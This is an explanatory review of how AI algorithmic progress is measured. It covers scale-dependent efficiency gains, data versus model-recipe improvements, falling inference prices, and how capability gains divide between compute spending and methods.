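In a reply to the LessWrong version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a reader objects that the result depends largely on two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Many people believe that their developers used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If an inefficient model is the first to reach some level of capability, the next model to match it will appear to show very fast progress, even if the newer model's methods are ordinary for its time. The higher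 rate may still be right for estimating how soon a competitor can copy a particular model cheaply, but it is a poor guide to how fast the best methods improve.

### Methods that pay off only at large scale

All these yearly rates depend on the assumption that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggest that this is wrong for the most important methods.

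The team first took a small modern transformer and replaced its components one at a time with older versions, including the way the model marks word order and the algorithm that adjusts its parameters. Most of the changes affected efficiency by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped, so multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over an LSTM, the kind of network that transformers displaced, while the measured improvement was 7.9-fold.

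The team then compared LSTMs and transformers of different sizes. To reach an easy target for loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. For a harder target it needed 29 times as much. Extended to a typical large run of 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the trend gives the following savings:

| Change | Saving in compute |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers, sized by Kaplan's advice | 352 times |
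| From Kaplan's split of parameters and data to Chinchilla's | 3.7 times |
| All other changes the team counted | 2.6 times |
| Total | about 3,360 times |

The first two changes, whose value depends on the size of the training run, make up 88% of the total when measured logarithmically. In a run of 10^16 FLOP, all the changes together might save a factor of about 20, which is less than the improvement in hardware over ten years.

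The team extrapolated far beyond its experiments, in which the largest transformer had 29 million parameters. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain when the team varied the measured difference between LSTMs and transformers by 25% in either direction, but the exact multipliers are much less certain.

If compute savings grow with scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline model. The study gives the example of mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. If developers trained these models with more compute every year but invented nothing new, the models' efficiency would appear to rise 63% a year compared with an LSTM, entirely because the training runs were getting larger. The rate of progress would be zero compared with an ordinary transformer, because the savings over a transformer are a constant factor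 of two.

The same problem affects companies' measurements of their own progress. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Matching the newer model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10^26 FLOP, so efficiency seems to have risen by a factor of 3.3. But if the company used the new methods in a run of 10^25 FLOP, the resulting model might only match one trained with 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP using the old methods. The gain at constant compute would then be a factor of 2.5, and the rest of the apparent gain would come from the larger run.

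Davidson expects this bias to be small when a company compares models only months apart, but it is much larger in comparisons that span a decade. Scale dependence also limits how cheaply a small developer can match an old model. Modern methods save a smaller proportion of compute at GPT-2's scale than at GPT-4's, so a rate measured on the largest models would overstate how much the compute needed to match GPT-2 has fallen.

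### Better data or better model design

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate improvements in training text from improvements in models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published model recipe (the network's design and training settings) and a public collection of text. They then paired recipes and collections from different years and trained models on these combinations, using up to 10^19 FLOP per run.

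The oldest combination was GPT-2's recipe with OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens of text similar to GPT-2's own training data. The newest recipe was OLMo 2, and the newest text included Ultra-FineWeb, which draws on far more of the web and uses a trained classifier to select useful pages. Models trained on different texts are hard to compare by loss, so Patel and Han used average scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice.

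At 10^19 FLOP, six years of improvements cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 for data and 3.7 for recipes. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, so newer text helped old recipes as well as new ones. If the reductions multiply, the total is a factor of about 44, or 1.9 per year. This is slower than either estimate by Ho's teams, which would be expected if many gains appear only at larger scale. The experiment also used only public methods and data, and companies may have better ones.

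There are good reasons to doubt that data would matter as much for a large model. The runs used about a thirty-thousandth of GPT-3's compute. Models this small have little capacity, so learning from poor text leaves less for anything more useful. Patel and Han think a large model has enough spare capacity to learn from both good and bad text.

Large models also need much more text. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^19 FLOP would train a model with about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens, so even OpenWebText is big enough. Chinchilla itself needed 1.4 trillion tokens. A developer who filters strictly at that scale may have to repeat the remaining text dozens of times, which works less well than using a larger collection of lower average quality. To make leading models cheaper to run, developers may train them on up to 100 times as many tokens per parameter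 as Chinchilla, which makes the shortage worse.

The experiment probably also understates the value of model design. Many innovations keep training stable across thousands of chips or reduce the memory it needs. A run of 10^19 FLOP works without them, so they save almost nothing at that scale, but a much larger run could fail without them. Measuring savings at a fixed small scale misses their main benefit, which is to let developers use more compute.

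### The price of using a model

A developer pays for a training run once and can spread the cost over all the model's users, but every answer needs new computation. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* stresses this difference for reasoning models, which may need long outputs to solve harder tasks. Users can therefore pay more for the best answers even as the price of older capabilities falls.

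Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, followed the cheapest way to reach fixed scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 the cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter. After four quarters, 0.53^4 or about 8% of the original price remains, a 13-fold fall in a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, summarize how the rate varies:

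| Case | Fall per quarter | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 47% | 13 times |
| Game-based puzzles | 39% to 43% | 7 to 10 times |
| Mathematics | 50% to 52% | 16 to 19 times |
| Just after a model first reaches a score | 66% | 75 times |
| Two years later | 32% | 4.7 times |

A score of 75% on GPQA Diamond cost about $0.30 a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Luna, it cost $0.0004. Roodman and Bye call the earlier model o3, although the release date they give is that of o3-mini. This 725-fold fall works out to about 80-fold a year, close to the rate they find for newly reached scores. They suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up. If so, some of the early fall in price would come from lower profit margins rather than cheaper computation.

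The rate of price decline also depends on the benchmark and the score chosen. Epoch AI had previously found that it ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. Prices can also understate costs when investors subsidize the sellers, as one reader noted in response to Roodman and Bye.

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found a much slower decline than Roodman did, using a broader set of prices that covered 3,208 models from 86 providers. Over 2025 and 2026, the price per token of the same models fell by about 10% a year. Adjusted for the quality of the models on sale, the price per token fell by about 52% a year. One likely reason for the difference is that Roodman tracks only the cheapest model that reaches a given score, while many customers use more expensive ones.

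In Zhu's data, the price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models increased the number of tokens used per task faster than the price per token fell. A customer who needs only a fixed level of ability can save a great deal by switching to cheaper models, but one who always moves to the newest reasoning model may save nothing.

Zhu's quality adjustment is sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Removing benchmarks with signs of contamination left the ranking of models almost unchanged, but it shifted the estimated price trend by 0.49 log points a year, two thirds of the trend itself. This can happen because a price index depends on the size of the gaps between models as well as their order.

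### Spending or methods

Spending may drive capability. GPT-3 used nearly the same design as GPT-2 with about a hundred times the compute, and Ho's 2024 study attributes most of the fall in loss up to 2023 to larger models and datasets. If the most valuable methods save little compute in small runs, a developer also needs a large budget to benefit from them.

The opposite interpretation is that methods and data matter more, and the reasoning models are the best evidence for it. o3 was far more capable than GPT-4o with almost the same pretraining loss. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that the shift to reasoning was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though at a higher cost per answer. The open-weight models that Ivanov studied also gained 6.9 ECI points a year at a fixed loss, although part of that gain may have come from longer answers,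 which cost more to generate.

The balance depends heavily on the estimate of algorithmic progress. If training compute grows 4.5 times a year, the shares on a logarithmic scale are:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Source | Share due to methods and data | Share due to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 times | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 40% | 60% |
| 4.5 times | *What's going on with AI progress and trends* | 50% | 50% |
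| 6 times | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 54% | 46% |
| 50 times | Top of the 2025 range | 72% | 28% |

If the bottom of the 2025 range is correct, efficiency does not improve at all and compute accounts for all of the gains. The central estimates divide the gains almost evenly between compute and efficiency, and the data are not good enough to determine which contributed more.

A better estimate would not settle the question, because developers find new methods by spending on compute. Researchers propose ideas, but they need experiments to learn which ones work, and some ideas show their value only in large runs. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula for this:

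Rate of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Under this formula, a company that quadruples its research compute with the same staff progresses 1.9 times as fast. If it also quadruples its research labour, whether human or AI, it progresses four times as fast. The exponents are assumptions, but the formula shows why progress can't be attributed to either input alone.

The division affects estimates of how much AI speeds up its own development. METR estimated that AI caused 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli argues that faster researchers give a company a reason to buy more compute for experiments, and puts AI's share below 50% when this extra compute is counted separately.

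Kaplan, who helped establish the case for scale in 2020, now says that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP supports his view, at least for that company. He also considers compute important for research, and the two views are compatible because a company can keep its final runs fairly small by spending heavily on the experiments that make them efficient.

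The case that spending drove progress is therefore stronger for the years up to 2023, when developers mostly enlarged their pretraining runs. Since then, better methods have probably explained more of the difference between successive released models, but total spending on compute has kept growing quickly, and much of it has gone into the search for those methods. Companies could help resolve the remaining disagreement by training models with each year's methods and the previous year's compute, and Davidson has asked them to publish such results.
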